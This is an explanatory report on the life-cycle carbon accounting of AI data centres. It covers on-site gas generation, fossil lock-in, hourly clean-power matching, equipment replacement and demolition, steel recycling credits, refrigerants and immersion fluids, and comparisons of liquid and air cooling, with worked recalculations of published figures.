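### Gas turbines behind the meter

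A data centre typically takes 18 to 36 months to build, according to Song and colleagues, while grid work takes five to ten years. Many developers therefore plan to install their own gas turbines "behind the meter", on the customer's side of the grid connection. Ireland's grid operator has required data centres of 10 megavolt-amperes or more to provide on-site or nearby generation since December 2025.

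On-site generation makes attribution easier, because the plant serves a known customer. Xie and colleagues blend the two sources by their share of the supply:

Facility carbon intensity = grid share × grid factor + on-site share × on-site factor

The on-site factor applies only when a plant is physically dedicated to the data centre's everyday load. A contract with a nearby gas or solar plant doesn't count, and neither do backup generators.

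They expect on-site plants to supply 20% of the electricity for American AI data centres by 2030, mostly from simple gas turbines that don't recover waste heat. In Tennessee, on-site gas raises average emissions for AI data centres from the grid's 330 grams per kilowatt-hour to 512. In Texas, AI data centres would emit about 17 million tonnes in 2030 if the grid became no cleaner. Expected improvements to the grid would cut this to 10 million, but on-site gas would bring it back up to 16 million.

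Xie and colleagues call the difference between on-site and average grid emissions a "penalty", which fairly describes the attributional result. The consequential penalty could be smaller, because supplying these data centres from the grid might also have required new gas plants.

The embodied emissions of gas turbines add only about 0.4 grams per kilowatt-hour. Leaks from wells and pipelines, which Xie and colleagues leave out, add far more. Methane causes about 30 times as much warming as the same weight of CO2 over a century, so each 1% of gas that leaks adds roughly 60 grams per kilowatt-hour for a plant that emits 544.

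Estimates for planned gas projects are much higher. Nelder (2026), in *TT#15*, collects several of them:

| Estimate | What it covers | Million tonnes of CO2 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | 99 proposed plants, 126 GW | 318 |
| Nelder, scaled from Bloomberg | 189 GW of proposals identified by Global Energy Monitor | 447 |
| Highest figure that Nelder gives | American data centres in the pipeline | up to 662 |

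Nelder's figure seems to contain an error, because scaling 318 million tonnes from 126 to 189 gigawatts gives 477 million tonnes. This total is about a third of the 1,485 million tonnes that the American power industry emitted last year.

By contrast, Xie and colleagues' results imply only about 19 million tonnes a year from American sites with on-site power in 2030. They count documented on-site supply at AI data centres and allow for projects that fail or start late, while the estimates in the table assume that developers build everything proposed. Xie and colleagues expect American AI data centres to have 35 gigawatts of capacity in total by 2030, so most of the 189 gigawatts of proposed gas capacity can't be running by then. Nelder warns that the proposals include duplicates and projects unlikely to be built, so his totals are best read as upper limits.

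Backup generators also pollute the air. *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* estimates that testing one 2.5-megawatt diesel generator for 100 hours a year emits over 5 tonnes of nitrogen oxides, which help to form ozone, and 0.3 tonnes of particulates. A 30-megawatt site has 10 to 15 generators. Testing 12 of them at full power for 100 hours each would release about 60 tonnes of nitrogen oxides. The carbon emissions would be minor, because the tests would produce only about 1% as much electricity as the site uses in a year.

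The study also gives a much lower figure of around 12 tonnes a year for a large data centre. Shorter tests or partial loads could explain some of the gap. Texas often exempts emergency generators from detailed modelling of how their pollution spreads, so the combined effect of several neighbouring sites can go unassessed, and a carbon footprint doesn't measure it either.

### Does expected AI demand keep fossil plants open?

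*Estimating the growth in emissions from AI data centres* (Vanderbauwhede, 2026) argues that AI can raise emissions before anyone uses the new data centres. Hype creates an expectation of huge demand, so electricity companies build fossil plants and delay closing old ones. They would otherwise phase these plants out, because renewables are cheaper. Once the plants are available, their owners want to sell as much electricity as they can.

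Some of this is well supported. The Texas air-quality study reports that utilities expected up to 78 gigawatts of new data centre load by 2030, which the state's grid operator cut to 39 gigawatts based on past experience. A company that planned for the higher figure would build far too much. The gas proposals also show developers turning to fossil power. Common Dreams' *Driven by US and China, Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers* (2026) reports an International Energy Agency (IEA) projection that American data centres may rely on gas for 60% of their power.

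The argument that having extra gas plants available leads to higher emissions is weaker. A gas plant burns fuel only when it can sell its electricity for enough to cover the fuel, and wind and solar farms can usually undercut it because they have no fuel costs. If the data centres never open, many of the extra gas plants would run very little. They could still do some harm, for instance by making new renewable projects less profitable.

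The argument also gives AI too much weight at the global level. In his abridged version, *The growth the AI industry wants is disastrous for climate change*, Vanderbauwhede reports that the carbon intensity of electricity is falling by 2.5% a year while emissions rise by 2.3%. These rates imply that generation is growing by almost 5%, or roughly 1,500 TWh, a year. In the IEA scenario cited by Song and colleagues, all data centres together add 530 TWh between 2024 and 2030, or about 88 TWh a year. That would be around 6% of the global growth, though the share is much higher in places like Texas and Virginia.

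Vanderbauwhede's emissions estimates don't depend on this argument. He multiplies projected electricity use by the global average carbon intensity, an attributional method, and adds embodied emissions from buildings and servers. In the IEA's scenarios, electricity use grows from 250 TWh in 2020 to between 750 and 1,750 TWh in 2035. He estimates that annual emissions would grow from about 150 million tonnes to between 350 and 1,250 million over the same period. Under faster growth scenarios from the consultancy McKinsey, emissions in the worst case would use up the world's entire carbon budget for 2040.

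These totals should be read with care because the IEA's scenarios cover all data centres, not just those used for AI. Xie and colleagues identified AI sites that used 57 TWh in 2024, compared with the IEA's 416 TWh for all data centres. Their method may miss some AI sites, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Vanderbauwhede also assumes that servers are replaced every three years, while Google assumes six. The shorter lifespan roughly doubles the servers' embodied emissions per year of use.

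His model leaves out electricity supply infrastructure, so it doesn't count emissions for the new power plants and lines in his argument. Testing the argument properly would require modelling which plants open and close with and without the expected AI demand. The PJM study comes closest to this, but its rules steer the region towards renewables in every case.

### Matching clean power hour by hour

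A data centre that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. If it contracts with a solar farm that generates the same amount in eight hours of sunshine, all its electricity counts as carbon-free under annual matching, but only the 800 megawatt-hours it uses while the sun shines count under hourly matching. If the other 1,600 come from a grid at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, the daily average is 267 grams per kilowatt-hour.

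The consequential result depends on the solar farm's surplus and on who caused the farm to be built. If gas plants at 500 grams adjust their output at all hours, there are three simple cases:

- The contract made the solar farm possible, and its surplus displaces gas power. This saves as much as the data centre causes at night, so the net effect is zero.
- The contract made the farm possible, but the grid already has too much solar power at midday. The surplus saves nothing, and the result is 333 grams.
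- The farm would have opened anyway, so the data centre causes the full 500 grams.

Hourly matching gives 267 grams in all three cases, so it is still a way of assigning clean power and doesn't prove what a purchase changed. But it does reward companies for buying power at the hours when they need it. Schneider and colleagues cite modelling which found that hourly and local matching cleans up grids more than annual matching, even when a company covers less than 100% of its use.

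Hourly matching raises Google's market-based figure for 2023 from 135 to 212 grams per kilowatt-hour, which removes a third of the credit for its clean power purchases. In regions where Google has over 90% carbon-free power on an hourly basis, the average was 31 grams.

At that level, emissions from building the clean power supply become significant. Solar construction adds about 15 grams per kilowatt-hour on the assumptions used earlier. Supplying power at night also requires batteries, and Shao and colleagues estimate that making them emits 109 tonnes per megawatt-hour of storage. With one full cycle a day for 18 years, a battery adds another 17 grams per kilowatt-hour delivered. Stored solar power would then carry about 32 grams per kilowatt-hour from construction alone, slightly more than the 31 grams that Google counts for all its electricity in those regions.

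## What happens when equipment and buildings are replaced or demolished?

A data centre keeps adding embodied emissions after it opens. Operators replace servers every few years and replace batteries, power supplies and chillers every four to 20 years, and the building is eventually demolished. Assessments often group these three events, although their emissions differ greatly. The table shows what each adds over 20 years in the 1-megawatt model by Lin and colleagues.

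| Event | Assumed interval | Added in 20 years (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing servers and network gear | 4 to 5 years | 9,555 |
| Replacing batteries, power supplies, racks and cabling | 4 to 15 years | 571 |
| Demolishing the building | 50 years | No separate figure |

Manufacturing causes about 90% of the model's embodied emissions. Disposal therefore has to fit into the remaining 10%, along with transport, installation and maintenance.

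### How long do servers last?

Lin and colleagues assume that servers last four years, and Google assumes six. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, surveyed operators and found an average of about 41 months, down from 44 in 2023 (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, 2026). *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (Uptime Institute, 2026), another summary of the same survey, reports that a third of operators replace servers every three years or less, and 18% every six years or more. Those shares suggest an average of around four years, so 41 months may be a little low. Both summaries rely on what operators said they typically do. Most of these operators run ordinary corporate data centres, so AI servers could have quite different lifespans.

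Keeping the model's servers for five years instead of four would cut their embodied emissions from 570 to 456 tonnes a year. The 114-tonne reduction roughly equals the embodied emissions attributed each year to the entire building and its plant.

But newer servers do more work per kilowatt-hour, so keeping old ones can raise electricity use. Wadenstein and Vanderbauwhede modelled this trade-off with efficiency improving by 17% a year. On Sweden's very clean grid, the best server life was around ten years. In Taiwan, where electricity causes far more emissions, faster replacement was better. They also criticise the 1-megawatt model because its replacement servers are no more efficient than the old ones. An AI company might use the power it saves to run more chips, though, which would increase its computing without reducing its electricity use.

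### From 1,829 to 2,400 tonnes

Three groups of equipment cause the whole increase in the embodied emissions of the model's building and plant over 20 years:

| Equipment | Years in which it is replaced | Added tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-acid batteries | 5, 9, 13 and 17 | 141 |
| Uninterruptible power supplies | 13 | 107 |
| Racks, network cabling, raised floor and other items | 16 | 323 |

The total depends heavily on how many years the assessment covers. In the model, chillers, air handlers, pumps, generators, switchgear and the equipment that distributes power to the racks last exactly 20 years. Replacing them in year 21, along with another set of batteries, would add 1,053 tonnes and bring the total to about 3,450. If the chillers lasted only 15 years, replacing them would add 318 tonnes within the first 20 years.

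These service lives are assumed rather than taken from any operator's maintenance records. More than half the increase comes from replacing racks, cabling and similar items after 15 years. An operator might keep a usable raised floor for much longer, or replace the cabling each time it installs a new generation of AI servers.

Lithium-ion batteries last more than ten years, and Schneider Electric found that their carbon footprint is slightly lower than that of lead-acid batteries. If it compared one set of each, using two lithium-ion sets over 20 years instead of five lead-acid sets could cut the footprint by a little over 100 tonnes. If the comparison already accounts for the longer life of lithium-ion batteries, the saving is slight.

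Some comparisons also depend on what happens to the equipment after use. *Using whole life carbon assessment to optimise design for data centres* (Huang, 2023) compared a battery-based backup system with one that stores energy in a spinning flywheel. The flywheel system had a 54% smaller carbon footprint over 25 years, but this result depends on the assumption that its engine block, alternator and other major parts were fully recyclable.

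### Who gets the credit for recycled steel?

Steel from a demolished building has value as scrap, and analysts have two main rules for counting the emissions involved. Under the cut-off rule, a building's footprint includes the emissions from making its steel, but leaves out earlier emissions from any scrap used to make it. The building gets no credit for the scrap it later supplies. Under the avoided-burden rule, the building gets a credit because its scrap will replace newly smelted steel, but its footprint also includes added emissions for the scrap it used.

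Climatiq's *Steel*, an entry in a database of emission factors, gives figures for structural steel from the industry association worldsteel. A tonne causes 1,610 kilograms of emissions, or 1,410 after subtracting a recycling credit of 200, which assumes that 85% of the steel is recovered after use.

The credit is this small because worldsteel (2023) gives it only for net scrap, which is the scrap recovered at demolition minus the scrap used to make the steel. If each kilogram of scrap avoids 1.5 kilograms of emissions, a round number for illustration, a credit of 200 kilograms of emissions corresponds to about 133 kilograms of net scrap. Demolition yields 850 kilograms of scrap, so the original tonne of steel would have contained about 717 kilograms of scrap.

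| Method | Calculation | Emissions per tonne of steel (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| No scrap used and no credit | 1,610 + 717 × 1.5 | 2,685 |
| Cut-off | Production only | 1,610 |
| Avoided burden | 1,610 − 133 × 1.5 | 1,410 |
| Credit counted twice | 1,610 − 850 × 1.5 | 335 |

The mistake in the last row is easy to make. The 717 kilograms of old scrap have already lowered the production figure from 2,685 to 1,610, but the analyst still claims a credit for all 850 kilograms of new scrap, as if the steel had been made without any old scrap.

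Double counting can also happen between two assessments that each follow their own rules correctly. If the assessment of a demolished data centre includes the 200-kilogram credit, and the assessment of the next building counts the same scrap as having no emissions from its original production under the cut-off rule, the saving is counted twice. To help prevent this, worldsteel also publishes results with production, end of life and the benefit of recycling in separate columns, following the European standard for construction products. The recycling benefit is reported in stage D, which is not included in the building's own total.

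The correct credit is small compared with the construction emissions of a whole data centre. Data4's site near Paris used 100 tonnes of steel per megawatt, which would give an emissions credit of about 20 tonnes per megawatt, or 1.5% of its construction emissions. Counting the scrap twice would raise the credit to nearly 130 tonnes per megawatt, or 10%.

Even the correct recycling credit is a forecast, because the steel in a new frame might not be recycled for 50 years. If steelmaking is much cleaner by then, the scrap will avoid fewer emissions. The steel figures also change. Worldsteel released a new dataset in May 2026, according to its *About our Life Cycle Inventory Data*.

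### Why Google claimed no credit

Schneider and colleagues estimated that recovering materials from Google's AI machines could offset up to 4% of their embodied emissions under the avoided-burden rule. Recyclers would collect aluminium, steel and copper from large parts such as heatsinks and enclosures. They would also shred the circuit boards and extract silver, gold, palladium and platinum while refining the copper. For a TPU v6e chip, 4% of embodied emissions is about 28 kilograms, less than half a percent of its lifetime emissions with location-based electricity.

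Recycling a chip has little potential to reduce emissions because most of the chip's emissions come from the energy and gases used to make it, and melting it down recovers only the metal. Reusing a whole machine could save more if the buyer would otherwise have bought a new one.

Google claimed no credit for reuse or recycling in the study because the amount depends on each machine's second life and how recyclers treat it. Lin and colleagues don't claim any either. Leaving the credit out of a headline figure seems right, since the 4% is a modelled maximum and nobody measured what recyclers recovered.

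### What if a hall is rebuilt after eight years?

AI racks can draw more than 100 kilowatts each, which is too much for air cooling, and most existing corporate data centres were built for far lower loads, according to *Retrofit & Modernization Strategies* by ASHRAE, an American society of heating and cooling engineers. The 1-megawatt model has 168 racks at 6 kilowatts each. Ten AI racks at 100 kilowatts each would use its entire power supply and leave most of the floor empty.

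If the operator rebuilds this hall for liquid cooling after eight years, the annual burden of the original hall depends on how much of it the operator can keep. The table spreads each part's burden over its own assumed life, or over eight years if the operator scraps it in the rebuild.

| What the operator scraps after eight years | Tonnes a year | Grams per kWh of IT energy at full load |
|---|---|---|
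| Nothing | 98 | 11 |
| Air handlers, racks, cabling, raised floor and rack power distribution | 138 | 16 |
| All of these, plus chillers, pumps and pipes | 174 | 20 |
| Everything except the building shell | 204 | 23 |
| Everything | 233 | 27 |

Complete demolition multiplies the annual burden by 2.4. Keeping only the shell helps little, because the shell accounts for 15% of the original emissions. Keeping the chillers saves more, and this may be possible because a liquid-cooled hall still has to release its heat outdoors. The figures exclude demolition work and the new equipment, which would have its own annual burden.

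An assessment published before the rebuild would miss this. With 20-year amortisation, it allocates only 732 of the 1,829 tonnes to the hall's users by the end of year eight. The other 1,097 tonnes go uncounted unless the analyst corrects the old results or assigns the remainder to the rebuilt hall.

Rebuilding can still be the right choice, since no decision can undo the original emissions. If the old hall would otherwise stand empty, refitting it could cause far fewer emissions than building a new one elsewhere. But if its ordinary servers still have customers, rebuilding may just move those customers to another new hall.

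### How often does this happen?

Nobody seems to have published a count of early demolitions, and there is little evidence on retrofits. In Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, 29% of operators said they had upgraded data hall space for high-density equipment in the past year, including those who had also built new space. But an upgrade could mean anything from a few racks to a whole hall, and the survey doesn't report what operators removed. Ordinary business software was also a more common reason for dense racks than AI was.

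An earlier survey by Uptime Institute (2025) found that 22% of operators used direct liquid cooling. Most said that the ease of fitting it into existing infrastructure determined whether it was viable.

Many old data centres stay open. More than a quarter of the operators surveyed by Donnellan and colleagues work in data centres over 15 years old. High demand, expensive equipment and long delivery times encourage owners to keep them running. A 20-year life therefore looks reasonable for ordinary data centres, but most AI data centres are too new to show how long they will last.

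Other halls become obsolete but remain standing. Bisnow's *AI Is Making Older Data Centers Obsolete, Yet Upgrades Are Rare* describes operators who find it easier to build new sites than to replace the plumbing, rewire the halls and strengthen the floors. One equipment supplier estimated that millions of square feet of outdated space stood practically abandoned. That supplier has a commercial interest in retrofits, and the article cites no survey to support the estimate. If the estimate is roughly right, this disused space accounts for a good deal of embodied carbon.

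The clearest case of early demolition is a Meta data centre in Temple, Texas. DCD's *Meta resumes construction of Texas and Idaho data centers* reports that Meta stopped construction in December 2022 and redesigned its data centres for denser AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Meta Temple* uses satellite images to show that a partly built hall of the old design was standing in February 2023 and had been demolished by April. The first two buildings of the new design were running by December 2025.

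No public figure exists for the concrete and steel lost at Temple. The old hall never ran a server, so a rule that divides each building's emissions by its electricity use would not assign the hall's emissions to any user. An analyst could add them to the new buildings' emissions or spread them over the company's whole fleet, as Google does with construction emissions.

Builders can also reuse materials from demolished buildings. Huang describes a project that began by demolishing an obsolete data centre, and says reusing materials would reduce the embodied carbon of its replacement, but gives no figure. ENR reports on a site in Virginia where a developer was clearing offices for a data centre. Metal went to reclamation facilities, and the developer planned to process the concrete for use on site. Crushed concrete usually replaces gravel, so it saves little carbon compared with avoiding new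 cement.

### Batteries, electronic waste and escaping gases

A carbon total gives little idea of the hazards in discarded equipment. The model's five sets of lead-acid batteries account for only 176 tonnes of emissions over 20 years, but their lead is harmful if recyclers handle it badly. Only about four in ten operators in the 2026 survey track electronic waste or equipment life cycles, and their records may not show where the equipment ended up.

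*Carbon Accounting and Beyond* (2026), a life cycle assessment of data centre IT equipment, found environmental burdens that a carbon-only assessment would miss. Cleaner electricity was the most effective way to cut emissions, but it involved trade-offs with other environmental impacts. The study also tested a common shortcut, multiplying the money spent on equipment by an emission factor, which gave an emissions estimate about 50% higher than the full assessment. With this method, higher server prices increase the reported emissions even if the servers are identical.

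Carbon totals include refrigerants, but mostly through assumed leak rates. Over 20 years, leaks from the model's chillers add the equivalent of 80 tonnes of CO2, or 480 at the higher leak rate that Data4 assumes. If technicians lost 10% of the refrigerant when they removed the chillers, that would add as much as 20 years of leaks at the lower rate. Losing all of it would add the equivalent of about 800 tonnes of CO2, more than the 571 tonnes from replacing plant.

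Even less information is available on sulphur hexafluoride, the insulating gas in some switchgear, because the 1-megawatt model leaves out the equipment that would contain it. A large AI campus might have switchgear containing 50 kilograms of the gas. Releasing all of it would cause as much warming as about 1,200 tonnes of CO2, while a leak of 0.5% a year would add the equivalent of only 6 tonnes annually. Without maintenance records, an analyst can't tell which figure is closer to the actual emissions.

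Immersion cooling, in which servers sit in a bath of non-conductive liquid, can use a fluid that has a small carbon footprint but may cause other harms. *Toxicological and environmental evaluation of the two-phase immersion cooling fluid* (Abele, Smallets and colleagues, 2026) reviews a fluid that boils at 49 °C and carries heat away as vapour. Over a century, a kilogram of it causes about as much warming as 10 kilograms of CO2, compared with roughly 1,300 for the refrigerant in the model's chillers. Losing 100 kilograms would therefore add only about one tonne to a carbon total.

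The fluid nevertheless meets the OECD's structural definition of PFAS, a large family of fluorinated chemicals that includes some very persistent pollutants. In a 28-day test, about 96% of it remained in the water. Outdoors, most would evaporate and break down in the air, where its estimated lifetime is 71 days. Abele and colleagues found low toxicity in rats but acute toxicity in fish, although evaporation during the tests made the fish results hard to interpret. Nearly all the studies came from the fluid's maker, Chemours. The studies measured the chemical's properties, but an assessment also needs data on how much escapes from a working data centre and during disposal.

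## How can cooling systems be compared on the same basis?

Published estimates of how much carbon liquid cooling saves over a data centre's life range from 15% to more than 50%. Most of the gap disappears once the percentages refer to the same total, because the highest estimate leaves out the electricity that runs the servers.

Cooling a data centre involves two separate choices, how to take heat from the chips and how to release it outdoors. The first affects fan power, server density and the size of the building, while the second largely determines how much water the site uses. A comparison that changes both at once can't show which one caused the difference in results.

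### How heat leaves the chip

In an air-cooled server, heat passes from the chip into a heat sink, a block of metal with thin fins. Small fans blow air over the fins and out of the rack. The warm air flows across coils filled with cold water, which carries the heat out of the hall. Some sites bring in filtered outside air instead and cool it on hot days by evaporating water into it.

Air is a poor carrier of heat. A litre of water absorbs about 3,500 times as much for each degree it warms. Air-cooled racks typically run at 7 to 10 kilowatts, according to *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus*, and Abele and colleagues put the practical limit for air at about 50. For denser racks, operators have three main liquid methods:

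- Cold plates are hollow metal plates that sit on the hottest chips. Pumps push a coolant, often treated water or a mix of water and glycol, through the plates and on to a heat exchanger, where it passes its heat to the building's own water loop. Memory and other parts often still rely on air, so the hall needs some fans and air handlers as well.
- In one-phase immersion, whole servers sit in a tank of liquid that doesn't conduct electricity. Pumps circulate the liquid past the servers and through a heat exchanger. The servers need no fans.
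- In two-phase immersion, the liquid has a low boiling point. It boils on the hot chips, and the vapour rises, condenses on a cooler surface and returns to the tank as liquid.

All four methods usually end with warm water leaving the hall, so an operator can often connect any of them to the same outdoor equipment.

### How heat leaves the building

Outdoor equipment comes in three main types:

- A cooling tower sprays warm water into a stream of outside air. Part of the water evaporates and takes heat with it, which can cool the rest below the temperature of the air.
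- A dry cooler blows outside air over sealed pipes. It evaporates nothing, but it can't make the water colder than the air.
- A chiller uses a compressor to make water as cold as the servers need in any weather. It still needs a tower or a dry cooler to release the heat, including the extra heat from the compressor.

A litre of water absorbs about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat as it evaporates, so a tower that relied on evaporation alone would need about 1.5 litres for each kilowatt-hour from the servers. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* modelled liquid-cooled data centres with evaporative towers in 57 cities and found on-site water use of 0.38 to 2.63 litres per kilowatt-hour of IT energy, depending on the weather. Towers use less water in cool climates, where much of the heat warms the air instead of evaporating water. They use more when the air is hot and dry, because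 it takes up more water, and when a chiller is running, because it adds to the heat that the tower has to release.

Companies often call liquid cooling "closed-loop", meaning that a fluid circulates in sealed pipes. These systems can still use water, because some towers spray it over the outside of the pipes and some dry coolers add it to the incoming air on hot days.

Filling a chilled-water loop for the first time takes little water compared with running a cooling tower. *Estimating data center water use* puts the first fill at roughly 0.5 to 1.5 million litres for a site with 100 megawatts of IT capacity. A tower using 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour would consume that much in three to eight hours at full load.

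### How much carbon does it cost to save water?

Suppose two data centres in the same climate each supply 1,000 kWh to identical servers. One has evaporative towers and a PUE of 1.15, and uses 1.8 litres of water on site per kilowatt-hour of IT energy. The other has chillers with dry coolers and a PUE of 1.30, and uses 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour.

| | Evaporative | Dry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
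| Electricity bought (kWh) | 1,150 | 1,300 | +150 |
| On-site water (litres) | 1,800 | 100 | −1,700 |
| Emissions at 400 g/kWh (kg) | 460 | 520 | +60 |
| Emissions at 50 g/kWh (kg) | 57.5 | 65 | +7.5 |

The dry site emits an extra 35 grams of carbon for each litre of water it saves on site if it uses the dirtier grid, and about 4 extra grams if it uses the cleaner one.

Power stations also use water to generate the extra 150 kWh that dry cooling needs. Dry cooling uses more water in total only if power stations consume more than about 11 litres per kilowatt-hour (1,700 litres ÷ 150 kWh). Most kinds of power station consume less than 5, according to *Estimating data center water use*.

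Hydropower can exceed the threshold because water evaporates from reservoirs, but the result depends heavily on how analysts count that evaporation. American hydropower consumes 84 litres per kilowatt-hour if the analyst attributes all the evaporation to electricity, but 4.3 if the analyst subtracts what would have evaporated without the dam and divides the rest equally among the reservoir's uses, such as irrigation and flood control. If a grid's other power stations consumed 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, the higher figure would push the average past 11 litres once hydropower supplied about 11% of the electricity. With the lower figure, even a grid that ran entirely on hydropower would stay below the threshold.

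The PUE of 1.30 assumes that dry cooling needs chillers, which may not hold for new AI hardware. Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, for example, can take water at up to 45 °C, which a dry cooler can supply when the outdoor air is at about 40 °C. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* estimates where cooling systems could run without chillers for at least 99.5% of the year. Dry coolers could do so on 77% of the world's land with water at 45 °C, and in every climate zone with water at 49 °C. Evaporative towers could do so in every climate zone with water at 33 °C.

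The model's median PUE was 1.075 for dry cooling and 1.083 for evaporative cooling. Dry coolers can have a slightly lower PUE because they lack the spray pumps that the model runs constantly in evaporative coolers, and because fans use very little power at low speed. The medians make dry cooling look somewhat better than it would for many operators, because they weight all water temperatures from 20 to 50 °C equally, while many operators run near the cooler end of that range.

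Server power also rises by about 0.28% for each degree the water warms, so raising the water from 30 to 45 °C adds about 4% to the servers' energy use for the same computing. The table applies this increase to the earlier example, using the two median PUEs as typical values.

| | Evaporative, 30 °C | Dry, 45 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Server electricity (kWh) | 1,000 | 1,042 |
| PUE | 1.083 | 1.075 |
| Total electricity (kWh) | 1,083 | 1,120 |
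| Emissions at 400 g/kWh (kg) | 433 | 448 |

The dry site now uses 37 kWh more electricity instead of 150 kWh more, even though its PUE is lower. Its extra carbon emissions on the dirtier grid fall from 60 kg to 15 kg. The best temperature also depends on the climate. In the model, total electricity use with evaporative cooling was lowest with water at 31 °C in Hong Kong and 21 °C in San Francisco.

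An operator can also combine the two methods. When the modelled towers sprayed water only on days above 20 °C, instead of whenever the air was above 1 °C, median water use fell from 1.21 to 0.37 litres per kilowatt-hour. With a threshold of 30 °C, it fell to 0.03.

### Microsoft's assessment of four cooling methods

*Using Life Cycle Assessment to Drive Innovation for Sustainable Cool Clouds* (Alissa, Nick and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) compares air cooling to cold plates and both kinds of immersion. The assessment includes virtual machines (the portions of a server that cloud customers rent), chips, servers, buildings and the grid. It covers raw materials, manufacturing, transport, operation and disposal.

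Compared with air cooling, the three liquid methods cut lifetime greenhouse gas emissions by 15 to 21%, energy demand by 15 to 20% and water consumption by 31 to 52%. Cold plates did about as well as immersion. The water figure includes water used in power generation and manufacturing, so it doesn't show how much water a data centre would save on site.

A comparison that starts from virtual machines is closer to the computing that customers receive than one that starts from a megawatt of servers. However, Microsoft's summary gives the results only as percentages and doesn't state the functional unit.

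The energy saving is too large to come from a lower PUE alone, at least at a site with Microsoft's average PUE of 1.12. Eliminating all cooling and power losses there would save only 11%. The rest may come from removing server fans, needing less hardware, or comparing liquid cooling with a less efficient air-cooled design.

Switching from a typical grid to fully renewable electricity cut emissions by 85 to 90% whatever the cooling method, four to six times the saving from liquid cooling. If liquid cooling saved the same share of the remaining 10 to 15%, it would cut emissions by another 1.5 to 3% of the original total.

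The study modelled general-purpose processors (CPUs), not AI accelerators. Microsoft expects similar improvements for AI chips and has planned a follow-up, but the comparison could be quite different. A rack too dense for air cooling has no air-cooled equivalent, so an analyst would have to model the same chips spread over more racks and a larger hall.

Microsoft also runs data centres and is already installing cold plates, so it has an interest in the outcome of the comparison. Some suppliers didn't provide manufacturing data, so the team developed formulas to estimate it. The company warns that the results are sensitive to design assumptions, and it has released the method so that others can enter their own data. It also notes that two-phase immersion currently relies on PFAS fluids, which face regulatory scrutiny in Europe and the United States. Microsoft doesn't use immersion cooling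 in its own data centres.

### Why did a Harvard thesis find a much larger saving?

Hassel (2025), in *Liquid versus Air*, modelled a 50-megawatt campus in Northern Virginia over 60 years, once with evaporative air cooling and once with immersion cooling. The functional unit is one megawatt of computing capacity. Hassel left out the manufacture of IT equipment, assuming it is the same in both designs.

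| | Evaporative air | Immersion |
|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| Building area (m²) | 20,000 | 7,820 |
| Cooling and other overhead (MWh a year) | 39,420 | 17,520 |
| Emissions from electricity (tonnes) | 1,089,955 | 484,424 |
| All other emissions (tonnes) | 12,323 | 4,590 |
| Total emissions (tonnes) | 1,102,278 | 489,015 |

Hassel's abstract reports reductions of up to 50%, and the detailed results show a total 55.6% lower for immersion cooling. Neither figure can be right for a whole data centre, because lowering PUE from 1.09 to 1.04 saves only about 5% of the electricity, and electricity causes about 99% of the emissions in both models.

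The electricity emissions appear to leave out the 438,000 megawatt-hours that the servers use each year, even though Hassel lists this figure among the inputs. Dividing each model's electricity emissions by its overhead electricity gives 461 grams per kilowatt-hour for both models, which is believable for a grid that burns a lot of fossil fuel. Dividing by the total electricity, including the servers', gives 38 grams for one model and 18 for the other, although both use the same grid.

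Adding the servers' electricity at 461 grams raises both totals by 12.1 million tonnes. The air-cooled campus then emits 13.2 million tonnes and the immersion-cooled one 12.6 million, about 5% less.

Hassel's 55.6% is a saving in cooling energy, and is not unusual for one. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* found that liquid cooling used 25 to 56% less cooling energy than air cooling at typical temperatures. But if cooling uses a tenth as much energy as the servers and PUE is 1.12, halving cooling energy saves only 4.5% of the site's electricity.

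The corrected 5% is well below Microsoft's 15 to 21%. Server fans probably explain part of the difference, because Hassel assumes the same IT load for both designs even though immersed servers need no fans. In Vertiv's comparison, removing most of the fan power cut IT power by 7%. Applying that cut to the immersion model would raise its electricity saving from 5% to 11%. Hassel's air-cooled design is also very efficient, so liquid cooling can save less.

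Immersion cooling also shrinks the building by 61%, because it cuts rack space by 69% and mechanical rooms by 91%. Lifetime emissions from everything except electricity fall from 246 to 92 tonnes per megawatt. On a carbon-free grid, this reduction would be immersion's entire emissions advantage.

Both inventories look incomplete, though. Materials and equipment for the air-cooled campus come to 154 tonnes per megawatt before opening, about a seventh of the figure for Data4's site near Paris, so the inventory probably omits much of the power supply equipment. The immersion campus has 20 tanks and about 19.5 tonnes of fluid, so each tank would hold about one tonne of fluid and 2.5 megawatts of servers, which seems far too little fluid for that much equipment. Correcting either inventory could change the 155 tonnes considerably.

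Hassel also assigns no water use to immersion cooling, because the model assumes outdoor equipment that uses no water. The same immersion tanks would use water if the operator connected them to a cooling tower.

### Counting pipes and pumping together

Microsoft and Hassel compare whole cooling methods, but embodied and operational emissions also trade off within a single method. Jadhav and colleagues compared 611 cooling layouts for the Frontier supercomputer, optimising both kinds of emissions together. In each layout, 25 units divided among two to six loops pass heat from the servers' coolant to the building's water.

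For each arrangement, a model calculated the water flows and temperature that used the least electricity in every ten-minute interval of a year's operating data. The team then added the emissions from making the plant to seven years of emissions from running the pumps and tower fans, assuming the grid gets cleaner over time.

| | Range across all arrangements (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Electricity for pumps and fans | 1,963–2,017 |
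| Embodied emissions | 1,357–1,500 |

The arrangements differ little in electricity use. Their embodied emissions vary more because of the pipes. Pumps, heat exchangers and other equipment account for 1,134 tonnes in every case, since the total cooling capacity stays the same.

The best arrangement has two loops and saves 50 tonnes compared with Frontier's four loops. About 40 of those tonnes come from construction. When the team varied the embodied emission factors by 30%, the total ranged from 2,767 to 3,830 tonnes, but two loops remained the best choice for carbon.

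However, Jadhav and colleagues associate two loops with about 22 hours of unplanned downtime a year and four loops with less than half an hour. These figures are industry targets rather than calculations for Frontier, but they may explain why its builders chose four. If four loops are required, regrouping the units still saves 30 tonnes.

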